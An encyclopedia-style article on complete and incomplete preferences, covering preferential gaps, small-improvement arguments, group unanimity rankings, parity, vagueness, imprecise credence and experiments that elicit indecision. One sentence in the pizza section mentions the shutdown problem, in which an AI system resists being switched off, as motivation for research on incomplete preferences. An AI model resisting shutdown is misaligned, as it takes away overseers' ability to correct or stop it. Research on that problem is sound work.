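# Preference completeness in individuals and groups

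## What it means for preferences to be complete

In decision theory and economics, an agent's preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or regards the two as equally good. Much of the standard theory of choice assumes completeness. Economists assume it, for example, when they represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Yet a person can compare two careers for months without reaching a conclusion, and a family can disagree about where to live. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) traces the formal study of incomplete preferences to a 1962 paper by the economist Robert Aumann.

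### The basic relations

A preference is an agent's evaluation of one item relative to another. The agent may be an individual or a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferences are also subjective, so "Ana prefers X to Y" differs from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y.

Most formal work starts from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent regards A as at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. Preferences are transitive when A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C. They are complete when, for any two options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds.

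There are thus four possibilities for a given pair. If both weak preferences hold, the agent is indifferent. If only one holds, the agent has a strict preference, in one direction or the other. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, meaning it neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. Completeness rules out only preferential gaps.

Nishimura and Ok say that economists often use transitivity to capture rationality, and that completeness is closer to decisiveness. They therefore count any transitive relation as a preference relation, complete or not, as long as each option is at least as good as itself.

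Everyday choices rarely require a full ranking. Someone who must pick one of five objects, and who knows that she prefers the first to all the others, does not need to compare the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps in a person's preferences by how she could resolve them. Some can be resolved in only one way, typically because she has a settled ranking but has not yet worked it out. Others can be resolved in several ways, and nothing determines beforehand which it will be. Still others cannot be resolved at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) describes how this can happen when a person finds several utility functions reasonable as guides to a decision and reaches no overall judgment where they conflict.

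### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent with a preference gap and an indifferent agent can both truthfully say that they prefer neither option, but they differ in how they respond to a small improvement. Take two options, A and B, and let A+ be A with a minor benefit added, such as a dollar. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls A+ a sweetening of A, meaning that it is just like A except that it is certainly better in some dimension the agent cares about.

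An agent who is indifferent between A and B must strictly prefer A+ to B, and the proof uses only transitivity. Indifference gives A ≽ B. Since A+ ≽ A, it follows that A+ ≽ B. Now suppose that B ≽ A+ also held. Together with A ≽ B, this would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for A+ over A. So A+ ≻ B. Therefore, an agent who has no preference between A and B, and still has none after the dollar is added to A, has a preference gap between A and B and was never indifferent.

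If the agent does prefer A+ to B, the test cannot show whether the agent was indifferent between A and B or had a gap so narrow that the extra dollar closed it. A smaller sweetening would reduce this doubt but not remove it. The proof also relies on transitivity, which can fail where differences are too slight to perceive. The standard illustration is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them, yet clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Such a person could be indifferent between A and B and prefer A+ to A, yet not prefer A+ to B.

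As Rabinowicz recounts, the philosopher Ruth Chang used small improvements to argue that two very different items can fail to be equal in value even though neither is better. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness.

### Two people and five pizzas

A group's preferences can be incomplete even when every member ranks all the options. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example in which two people, John and David, must choose one pizza together. Wentworth first came to the subject by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. He returned to it after the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make progress on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that does not resist being switched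 off.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Under the unanimity relation, the pair ranks one topping above another only when neither man ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Economists also call this the Pareto ordering. Nishimura and Ok give it as the most prominent example of an incomplete preference that arises because the decision-maker is several people, such as a committee or a family.

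Five toppings make ten pairs. Both men put cheese last, which settles four pairs, and sausage first, which settles three more. The remaining three pairs are among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, since David rates them 2 and 1 and John rates them 3 and 2. They disagree about anchovy and mushroom, which David rates 3 and 1 and John rates 1 and 2. They also disagree about anchovy and pepperoni, which David rates 3 and 2 and John rates 1 and 3. Together, the men therefore rank eight of the ten pairs and leave two gaps, both involving anchovy.

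The small-improvement test confirms that these are gaps. Pepperoni is in effect an improved mushroom, since it is better for both men, yet anchovy is unranked against either. We can also improve a topping directly by adding a side dish that gives each man the same extra utility, t. Anchovy with the side dish gives David 3 + t and John 1 + t, so it beats plain mushroom only once John's figure reaches 2, which requires t to be at least 1. Mushroom with the side dish beats plain anchovy only once David's 1 + t reaches 3, which requires t to be at least 2. Any t below 1 therefore leaves the gap open, whichever topping gets the side dish. If anchovy and mushroom were ranked as equally good, any positive t would settle the choice.

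No single utility function can represent this ranking. Such a function, u, would have to give one topping a higher number than another exactly when the pair prefers it, so "no preference" would have to mean equal numbers. The pair has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so u(mushroom) = u(anchovy) = u(pepperoni). But the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so u(pepperoni) would have to be higher. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the same contradiction arises whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. They call this condition strong incompleteness.

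Without pepperoni, the contradiction disappears. Assigning 0 to cheese, 1 to both mushroom and anchovy, and 2 to sausage matches every strict preference the pair has among the remaining four. But anyone who read the equal numbers as indifference would wrongly expect a free side dish to decide between mushroom and anchovy.

A weaker kind of numerical description is always possible in a finite case like this one. If the pair strictly prefers one topping to another, the preferred topping gets a higher number, but a higher number does not imply a preference. Many assignments meet this condition, and each corresponds to a completion, which Nishimura and Ok define as a complete ranking that keeps all the strict preferences and indifferences of the incomplete one. The pizza ranking has five completions, because anchovy can go below mushroom, level with it, between mushroom and pepperoni, level with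 pepperoni, or above pepperoni. John ranks anchovy below mushroom and David ranks it above pepperoni, so the other three completions match neither man's ranking.

### Choosing when no option is best

An option is optimal if the agent weakly prefers it to every other available option. It is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no available option to it. When preferences are complete, the optimal options are exactly the maximal ones. On the full pizza menu, sausage is both. But suppose the shop has run out of sausage. The pair prefers pepperoni to both cheese and mushroom, so neither of those is maximal. Pepperoni and anchovy are both maximal, because the pair prefers nothing on the menu to either of them. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. If the ranking is transitive, a finite menu always contains at least one maximal option, and if it contains exactly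 one, that option is also optimal.

The distinction between optimal and maximal choices matters because people often have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen (1997) calls this "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. If rationality required an optimal choice, John and David could not rationally order anything once the sausage was gone. If it requires only a maximal one, they may order pepperoni or anchovy, but not cheese or mushroom. Gustafsson states this second standard as the Maximization Rule, under which an agent may choose an option if and only if the agent prefers no feasible alternative to it.

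Cyclic preferences can rule out every option, which gaps in preferences never do on their own. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers less sugar in those comparisons for health reasons. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three for the sweetness. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Since the drinker prefers another cup to each one, none is maximal, and the Maximization Rule permits no choice.

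### Lotteries and expected utility

Many of the theorems about completeness concern options with uncertain results. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An agent conforms to expected utility theory when, for some utility function u, the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, Gustafsson derives the theory from completeness, transitivity, independence, and continuity. Roughly, independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference unchanged, and continuity requires that a small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset.

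When the options include lotteries, the spacing of the utility numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose a fair coin decides between anchovy and pepperoni. The toss has an expected utility of 2.5 for David and 2 for John, while mushroom for certain gives David 1 and John 2. David prefers the toss and John is indifferent, so the unanimity relation ranks the toss above mushroom, even though it does not rank anchovy alone against mushroom. If John's utility for mushroom were 2.5, his order of toppings would be the same, but he would prefer mushroom to the toss, and the unanimity relation would leave those two unranked as well.

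### What "no preference" can mean

The statement that an agent has no preference between two options may describe its attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists and psychologists now mostly understand preferences as mental evaluations. On that understanding, a person can have a gap in her preferences between two careers that nobody will ever offer her.

The statement may instead describe a pattern in the agent's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice rather than by mental states. A single choice cannot reveal a gap in preferences, since a hungry person with no preference between two pizzas will still take one, and economists have commonly believed that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, reject that belief. They relax a standard consistency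 condition on choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference, and show that an observer may then be able to tell an indifferent agent from an indecisive one. But Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, calls separating strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness a challenging task.

"No preference" can also mean that the agent keeps whatever it already has. Wentworth (2019) explicitly adopts this reading in *Why Subagents?* and distinguishes it from indifference, because an indifferent agent will switch back and forth as long as switching is free. In the pizza example, John and David hold one pizza, receive a few offers to exchange it for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one, so either can veto a trade.

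Under this veto rule, the order of the offers can determine the outcome. Suppose the pair start with cheese and are offered mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, in that order. They accept mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and they accept pepperoni. If anchovy is offered first, they accept it and end up keeping it, because David vetoes both mushroom and pepperoni. Their choices are path dependent, meaning that what they will accept now depends on how they arrived at the pizza they hold.

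An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. John and David don't switch toppings, although each has a definite opinion about every pair. An indifferent trader may also refuse swaps in both directions if each swap takes a little effort. A person with a real gap in her attitudes may swap back and forth on a whim. An agent's refusal to trade is therefore weak evidence about what it thinks of the options.

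Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a single agent can have gaps in its preferences and still be rational, which is a question about evaluation. When every member of a group ranks all the options but the group does not, the explanation lies largely in the group's decision rules. It is harder to say which results about individuals also hold for groups, and vice versa. Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any consistent set of preferences, including a single person's, but conclusions about committees may still not apply to individuals. One committee member can agree to give up a veto in exchange for a concession from another, while a person who cannot rank two careers may have no internal parties who could make such a deal.

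## Whether one person can lack a ranking of two options

A person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist may find that neither career seems better for her. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this choice to argue that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and Raz thought that it might not be. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it is the usual starting point for the view that one person can rationally have a preferential gap.

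### The small-improvement argument

Let L be the legal career, C the musical career, and L+ the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. The argument, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives it, runs as follows:

1. L is neither better nor worse than C.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.
4. Therefore, L is not better than C, worse than C, or equally as good as C.

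The conclusion follows from transitivity, as in the earlier test for telling a gap from indifference.

A version about preferences is older than Raz's version about value. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce presented it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. The preference version uses "she prefers" where Raz's uses "is better than", and its conclusion is that she has a preferential gap between the careers.

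Someone could accept the argument about value and still think that a rational person ranks everything. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another when reason requires us to prefer it, and that two options are on a par when reason permits a preference in either direction. Two people could then rank law and music in opposite ways without either making a mistake, and neither would have a gap. To show that gaps are rational, we must add that reason also permits a person to have no ranking of the two careers. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, define preferential gaps using a similar pair of careers, lawyer and poet, but call it "far from clear" that reason permits them.

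### Testing the premises

The premise that L+ is better than L seems safe because only the salary has changed. But Chang warns in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that a small change to a career can make a new consideration relevant, or make the career worse as a whole because of how its parts fit together. For example, a lawyer might resent a raise that came with an expectation of loyalty to the firm. We can avoid the problem by stipulating that she would choose L+ over L.

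It is harder to establish that neither L nor C is better, because having judged that neither career is better can feel the same as not yet having reached a judgment. Only the judgment supports the premise. The same difficulty affects the premise that L+ is not better than C. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is indeterminate because "better than" is vague. Espinoza and Johan Gustafsson also claimed that the two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict.

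This difficulty affects the version about preferences less. She may have failed to discover whether law would be better for her, but whether she prefers it is a fact about her own attitudes. She can still be wrong about those attitudes, and Bradley's *Pick the sugar* lists imperfect introspection among the reasons a person might find two goods incommensurable.

The argument also assumes that preferences are transitive, and *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that it gives no reason to keep transitivity rather than completeness. Suppose the person's preferences are complete. Then she must be indifferent between L and C, since she prefers neither, and between L+ and C for the same reason. Yet she prefers L+ to L, so the same three reactions show that her preferences are intransitive.

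The objection is right about the logic, but giving up transitivity creates a problem here. In the coffee example, indifference was not transitive because the drinker could not taste one grain of sugar. The lawyer can see the raise, so a defender of completeness needs another explanation for her indifference in both comparisons. Van Hees and colleagues show that the small-improvement argument is one of three similar arguments with the same conclusion. They suggest that such arguments threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete.

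Some philosophers dispute this conclusion on linguistic grounds. They hold that every comparative works like "taller than", so one of any two things must be at least as good as the other. Even if they are right, it would not follow that preferences are complete, because one career could be at least as good as another without a person preferring either or being indifferent between them.

### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

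The simplest explanation of the person's hesitation is that one career is better for her, or the two are exactly equal, and she does not know which of these is true. If so, more information should help. She might find the answer by spending a year in a law firm and a year in an orchestra, and someone who knew all the facts would not find the choice hard.

But ignorance does not easily explain why the raise fails to move her. Suppose she thinks law and music are equally likely to be the better career for her, by 10 units either way. The expected difference is zero, so she should be indifferent. If the raise adds 0.1 units to the legal career, the expected difference becomes 0.1 in favour of law, and she should choose law. A defender of the ignorance explanation can reply that she is making a mistake and ought to be moved, or that she has no precise probabilities to work with. But if the second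 reply is right, ignorance of value alone does not explain the gap in her ranking.

Chang doubts that, for every pair of very different careers, there is a precise truth about whether another dollar would make one better than the other. Her doubt is reasonable, though a defender of completeness could accept that there are such truths and that we can't detect them, as some philosophers say about the exact boundaries of "bald" and "heap".

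### Incommensurability and parity

Raz thought that there might be no ranking to discover. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the present debate to his work, in which two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. They illustrate the idea with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose, in wartime France, between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Advice from friends or experts would not settle whether his duty to his country outweighed his duty to his mother. If Raz is right, a person can have full information and still lack a ranking, and a small raise need not produce one. The person then has to choose without judging either option best.

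Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Chang thinks this is a mistake, because we can compare a career in investment banking with one in interior design even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She says such careers are on a par, and regards parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

Chang's main argument for comparability concerns Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that calling them equally creative seems wrong. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore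 comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". An argument of the same form would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The objection weakens the case for parity but does not show that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

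The disagreement between Raz and Chang makes little difference to completeness. Whether two careers are incomparable or on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, and the raise may not change that. The distinction matters more for how the person can choose between them. Chang thinks that someone who faces options on a par can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them. If she commits herself to the independence of design work, for example, she may make design the better career for her. She can also "drift" into design, choosing it for reasons she already had, without committing herself to it.

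### Vagueness in "better than"

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, argues that incommensurability is just vagueness. He relies on a standard theory of vague words. On this theory, "bald" has many possible sharpenings, each drawing an exact line between people who are bald and people who are not. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Similarly, a career in law might be better than one in music on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others. The ranking is complete on each sharpening, but it is indeterminate which career is better.

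Broome first defended this view with what he called the collapsing principle. On this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y's higher status in the comparison should be enough to make it better.

The collapsing principle rules out a zone of definite gaps if "better than law" has borderline cases. Musical careers ranging from dreadful to superb can each be compared with the same legal career. If some in the middle were definitely neither better nor worse than law, nor equally good, then, since "better" is vague, some careers above them would be borderline cases of being better than law. Law would definitely not be better than one of these borderline careers. By the collapsing principle, that musical career would then definitely be better than law, so it could not be a borderline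 case.

Broome now accepts Luke Elson's counterexample to the principle. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. These conclusions contradict each other, so the principle is false as a general rule.

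The counterexample does not contain a definite gap, because countries that are neither better nor worse than France are exactly as good as France. Broome also thinks that the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He now relies more on an argument from gradation. As a musical career improves, it should compare more favorably with law, even before it becomes definitely better. Vagueness allows for this, since the improved career is better than law on every sharpening on which the original was, and on some others. In a zone of definite gaps, every musical career has the same relation to law. Broome concedes that a defender of definite gaps could explain gradation in some other way. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability without the collapsing principle.

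If Broome is right, a raise that does not settle the choice should still incline the person somewhat more towards law. This may help explain why hard choices do not feel equally balanced throughout. But a person whose tastes fluctuate would also choose law more often after a raise, so such a shift would not distinguish vagueness from fluctuating tastes.

Chang objects that an arbitrary decision can settle a borderline case of a vague term but not a hard choice. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. If we arbitrarily declare banking the better of two careers, we still do not know how the careers compare. Other philosophers have suggested that the question feels open only because so much is at stake. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends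 on the answer, yet an arbitrary declaration does not seem to settle it.

Chang's example shows that high stakes are not the whole explanation, although the argument depends on the reader sharing her sense that the question stays open. She and Broome also disagree about whether a person must have made a mistake if a series of hard choices leaves them with something worse than an option they gave up.

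### Conflict that the person has not resolved

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a person can lack a ranking because her own commitments conflict. She may value both income and artistic fulfilment without having decided how much each should count. Until she resolves the conflict, she suspends judgment among several ways of ranking her options. Inquiry or reflection may resolve it later, but she may have to choose before then.

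Levi's rule for such choices is stricter than a rule that permits any maximal option. He allowed an option only if it was best on at least one ranking that the person still considered permissible, and he counted compromises between rankings as permissible too. Suppose law scores 10 for income and 0 for fulfilment, music scores 0 and 10, and a part-time legal job with evenings in an amateur orchestra scores 4 and 4. If income has weight w and fulfilment has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so the part-time job is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. But the job is maximal, because neither full-time career beats it on every weighting, so the less strict rule permits it.

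Mandler explains that someone torn between several utility functions has no single rate at which she would exchange one good for another. She gives up a unit of one good only for a large amount of the other, and she may demand a similarly large amount to trade back.

Gambles provide a further test. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a fair coin that decides between careers:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
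|---|---|---|
| Original | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

However the coin lands, the person has no preference between what the two gambles would give her. Some philosophers infer that she may rationally have no preference between the gambles. But the sweetened gamble offers the same chance of each career and an extra dollar for certain. If she is torn between several utility functions that all increase with money, the sweetened gamble has a higher expected utility on each. The view that she has an unresolved conflict therefore predicts that she will prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson defend the same preference without assuming several utility functions. They argue that considerations of fulfilment cancel out across the two outcomes, while financial considerations favour the sweetened gamble.

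### Gaps that come from belief

A person can also have gaps when she ranks every outcome but is unsure how likely the outcomes are. Bradley lists imprecise credence, a degree of belief that no single number captures, as a separate source of incomplete preferences. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for agents in this position. They have a set of probability distributions, P, and prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set:

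f ≻ g if and only if EUₚ(f) > EUₚ(g) for every p in P.

Suppose a friend offers a woman a bet on whether a new restaurant will still be open in two years. She wins $60 if it is open and loses $40 if it has closed. Her utility equals her gain or loss in dollars, and she considers every probability of survival from 0.3 to 0.6 reasonable. If that probability is p, the expected utility of the bet is 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40.

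| Probability of survival | Bet | Bet plus $5 | Opposite bet | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 25 | −20 | 0 |

The bet is better than declining if the restaurant's probability of surviving is 0.6 and worse if it is 0.3, so by Bewley's rule she prefers neither. She would still have no preference if she were paid $5 to bet, and would prefer betting only if the payment were more than $10. She also has no preference between declining and taking the opposite side, on which she loses $60 if the restaurant survives and wins $40 if it closes. If she assigned survival a single probability, she would prefer one side of the bet to declining unless that probability were exactly 0.4.

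Evidence can close this gap. If she learns enough to raise the bottom of her range from 0.3 to 0.45, the bet's expected utility is at least 5, and she prefers to take it. But narrowing the range is not always enough. With probabilities from 0.35 to 0.45, the expected utility still runs from −5 to 5, so the gap remains.

A choice of career may involve both this kind of gap and a conflict of values. The clarinettist may not know how likely she is to find work, and she may also be unable to weigh success in music against success in law. Information about orchestras would help her estimate her chances, but it might not help her decide how much success in music is worth to her.

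Bewley thought that erratic and even intransitive choices among options that his rule leaves unranked need not be irrational, because the person does not make them in pursuit of a goal.

### What the founders of utility theory thought

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms in the 1940s, assumed completeness, noting that economists customarily did so, for instance when drawing indifference curves, which join options that a person regards as equally good. But they conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide which of two alternatives she prefers. They were more confident that anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine facing each with a given probability.

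Their axioms let us measure utility on a single numerical scale, where only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. This is a good reason to assume completeness when building a theory, but not a reason to think that a person who cannot rank two careers has made a mistake.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) was more critical, calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He wrote that, like other axioms, it describes real life inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose. He developed a utility theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. It shows that an agent can evaluate lotteries systematically without ranking every pair, but not whether such an agent is rational. The main argument that it is irrational is that it could make a sequence of trades that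 leaves it worse off.

### Whether a gap requires several evaluators

Several of these accounts share a formal structure with the unanimity relation in the pizza example. Bradley represents a person's attitudes as a set of complete rankings, which he calls admissible completions, and says that when all of them favour one option, her overall preference must not favour the other. This structure does not imply that the person contains several evaluators.

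Raz's incommensurability and Chang's parity require only one person, who compares two careers and finds neither at least as good as the other. If a person can't rank two options because of ignorance, there may be many candidate rankings, but at most one is correct. Broome's sharpenings are ways of making the word "better" precise, and a person need not hold any of them as her own view. The probabilities in Bewley's set are more like a group of people with different opinions, but all the probabilities are used with the same utility function, so the group would disagree about the facts rather than about what to want.

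Levi's account comes closest to treating a person as a committee, because the conflicting commitments are the person's own. But even if we describe the clarinettist as having one part that cares about income and another that cares about music, she bears both the loss and the gain herself when she accepts less income for more music. John and David are separate people, and either can refuse a trade that benefits only the other.

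## How experiments separate a missing ranking from indifference

Most experiments on decision-making ask people to choose one of two options, and people with a preferential gap will choose one, as indifferent people will. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume preferences are complete. Without that assumption, a choice could reflect a preference, indifference or a gap.

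### Repeated choices and small bonuses

Asking the same question again is of limited help in telling a missing ranking from indifference. Someone who picks one gamble today and the other tomorrow may not have ranked them, but she may also be indifferent, have changed her mind or have made a mistake. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times each to find out whether people learn to choose more consistently or whether indifference accounts for their changing choices, neither of which involves a missing ranking.

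The small-improvement test can exclude exact indifference, but it is harder to apply when people make errors. Suppose a woman still picks each of two gambles about half the time after the experimenter adds a dollar to one of them. She may have no ranking of the two, or she may have complete preferences but misjudge the gambles by several dollars from one choice to the next. A bonus large enough to overcome such errors might also make her prefer the improved gamble even if she had no ranking before.

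Indifference is a serious rival explanation because it seems to be common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people tick as many items as they liked on each of 50 menus of gift cards. At the end, the computer drew one menu. Subjects who had ticked only some of its items could take one of those and keep all their cash, but lost money if they switched to an unticked item. Subjects who had ticked everything received an item at random, which is safe only for someone who does not mind which item she gets. The choices of 100 subjects came close to maximizing a utility function, and 83% of those subjects were indifferent between at least two items.

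This reading assumes that people who tick several items are indifferent among them. But a student who has no ranking between two gift cards might also tick both. Gerasimou has also combined a forced-choice treatment with a free-choice one to separate strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness.

### Paying to postpone a choice

In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Danan and Ziegelmeyer reported an early test of completeness in which people choosing among lotteries could postpone their decision for a small fee. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since she could take either option now and avoid the fee. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

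Subjects in this design may wait for reasons other than a missing ranking. A person who ranks every option today may expect to know more tomorrow, or may like to keep her options open. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that subjects may have unstable preferences or want to randomize.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a later experiment of this kind by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Some subjects could pay a small cost to put off choosing a headset until the end of the session, and 35% of them did so at least once. Subjects who had this option also chose more consistently than those who had to choose at once. We would expect this if some forced choices are arbitrary, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found signs that some subjects were working out their preferences as the session went on.

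### Letting people say that they do not know

Nielsen and Rigotti asked the question more directly. They recruited over 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main experiment, and had them compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One reference gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. The other paid $14 or $2. Subjects compared each reference gamble with 25 gambles and could answer that they ranked the first higher, ranked the second higher, ranked the two exactly the same, or did not know how they ranked them.

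Subjects had a reason to answer carefully because an algorithm used their answers to pick a gamble for them. It estimated each person's preferences from the pairs she had ranked, ignored the pairs she said she could not rank, and then picked a gamble for her in a choice she never saw. A careless ranking could therefore cost her money, while saying she could not rank a pair would only leave the algorithm with less information.

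In the October 2022 version, 39% of the main sample said at least once that they did not know, but rarely more than a few times. This answer made up about 3% of comparisons across all subjects. Those who used it did so in about 3.3 of their 50 comparisons on average, and the highest count for any subject was 17.

Several checks suggest that subjects did not use "I don't know" as another way of expressing indifference:

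- When subjects compared a reference gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know.
- In a separate treatment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When both gambles contained the same unknown amount, 3% of subjects said that they did not know. When the unknown amounts differed, 36% did.
- Subjects tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say that they did not know when the payoffs were far apart.

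Another check is less helpful. A person who cannot rank a gamble against the reference should not prefer the reference to a better version of that gamble. When subjects could not rank the original gamble but had a strict preference between the reference and the better version, they preferred the better version 87% of the time. The figure was 89% when they had called the original gamble equal to the reference, so this check does not separate a missing ranking from indifference. It counts only strict preferences, so it leaves out the informative case, in which the subject cannot rank the improved gamble either.

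Inattention probably does not explain most of these answers. Subjects took 10.5 seconds on average to say that they did not know and 8.8 seconds to state a strict preference, although the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is harder to rule out that some subjects had a ranking but had not yet worked it out. Halevy and colleagues also object that the payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers, and that a subject who would most like a random mixture of two gambles cannot convey this to the algorithm.

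Most of the gaps in this experiment seem to come from uncertainty about how much risk to accept, rather than from the imprecise beliefs in Bewley's theory. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap.

Every subject also faced the same comparisons with only two possible answers. Where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. If we also count these gaps, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. In support of this interpretation, they found that reversals were more common in comparisons where more subjects said they did not know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the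 two reference gambles.

The 98% figure deserves little weight because a person with complete preferences who evaluates gambles with some error would also reverse herself most often on the hard comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data cannot rule out this explanation. Subjects' intransitive choices point in the same direction as the reversals, but only weakly. When subjects had to choose, 29% of the violations of transitivity involved a pair that they had called equal or had been unable to rank, compared with 22% of the comparisons without a violation.

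### Choosing a mixture of two bets

Some experiments let people leave a decision to chance. A person who has no ranking of the options might welcome this, but so might someone who is indifferent or wants to hedge. Hedging is reasonable for a person who dislikes unknown odds. Suppose she can bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. If she picks red, she doesn't know her chance of winning, but if she lets a fair coin pick the color, her chance is 50% whatever the mix.

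In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), subjects compared a bet on a colour drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of colours with lotteries that had known chances of winning, and could mix the two. An indifferent person would want to mix at no more than one known chance of winning, because she prefers any higher chance to a lower one. About half the subjects made choices inconsistent with the combination of complete preferences and certainty independence, the assumption that mixing two options with the same known lottery never changes how a person ranks them.

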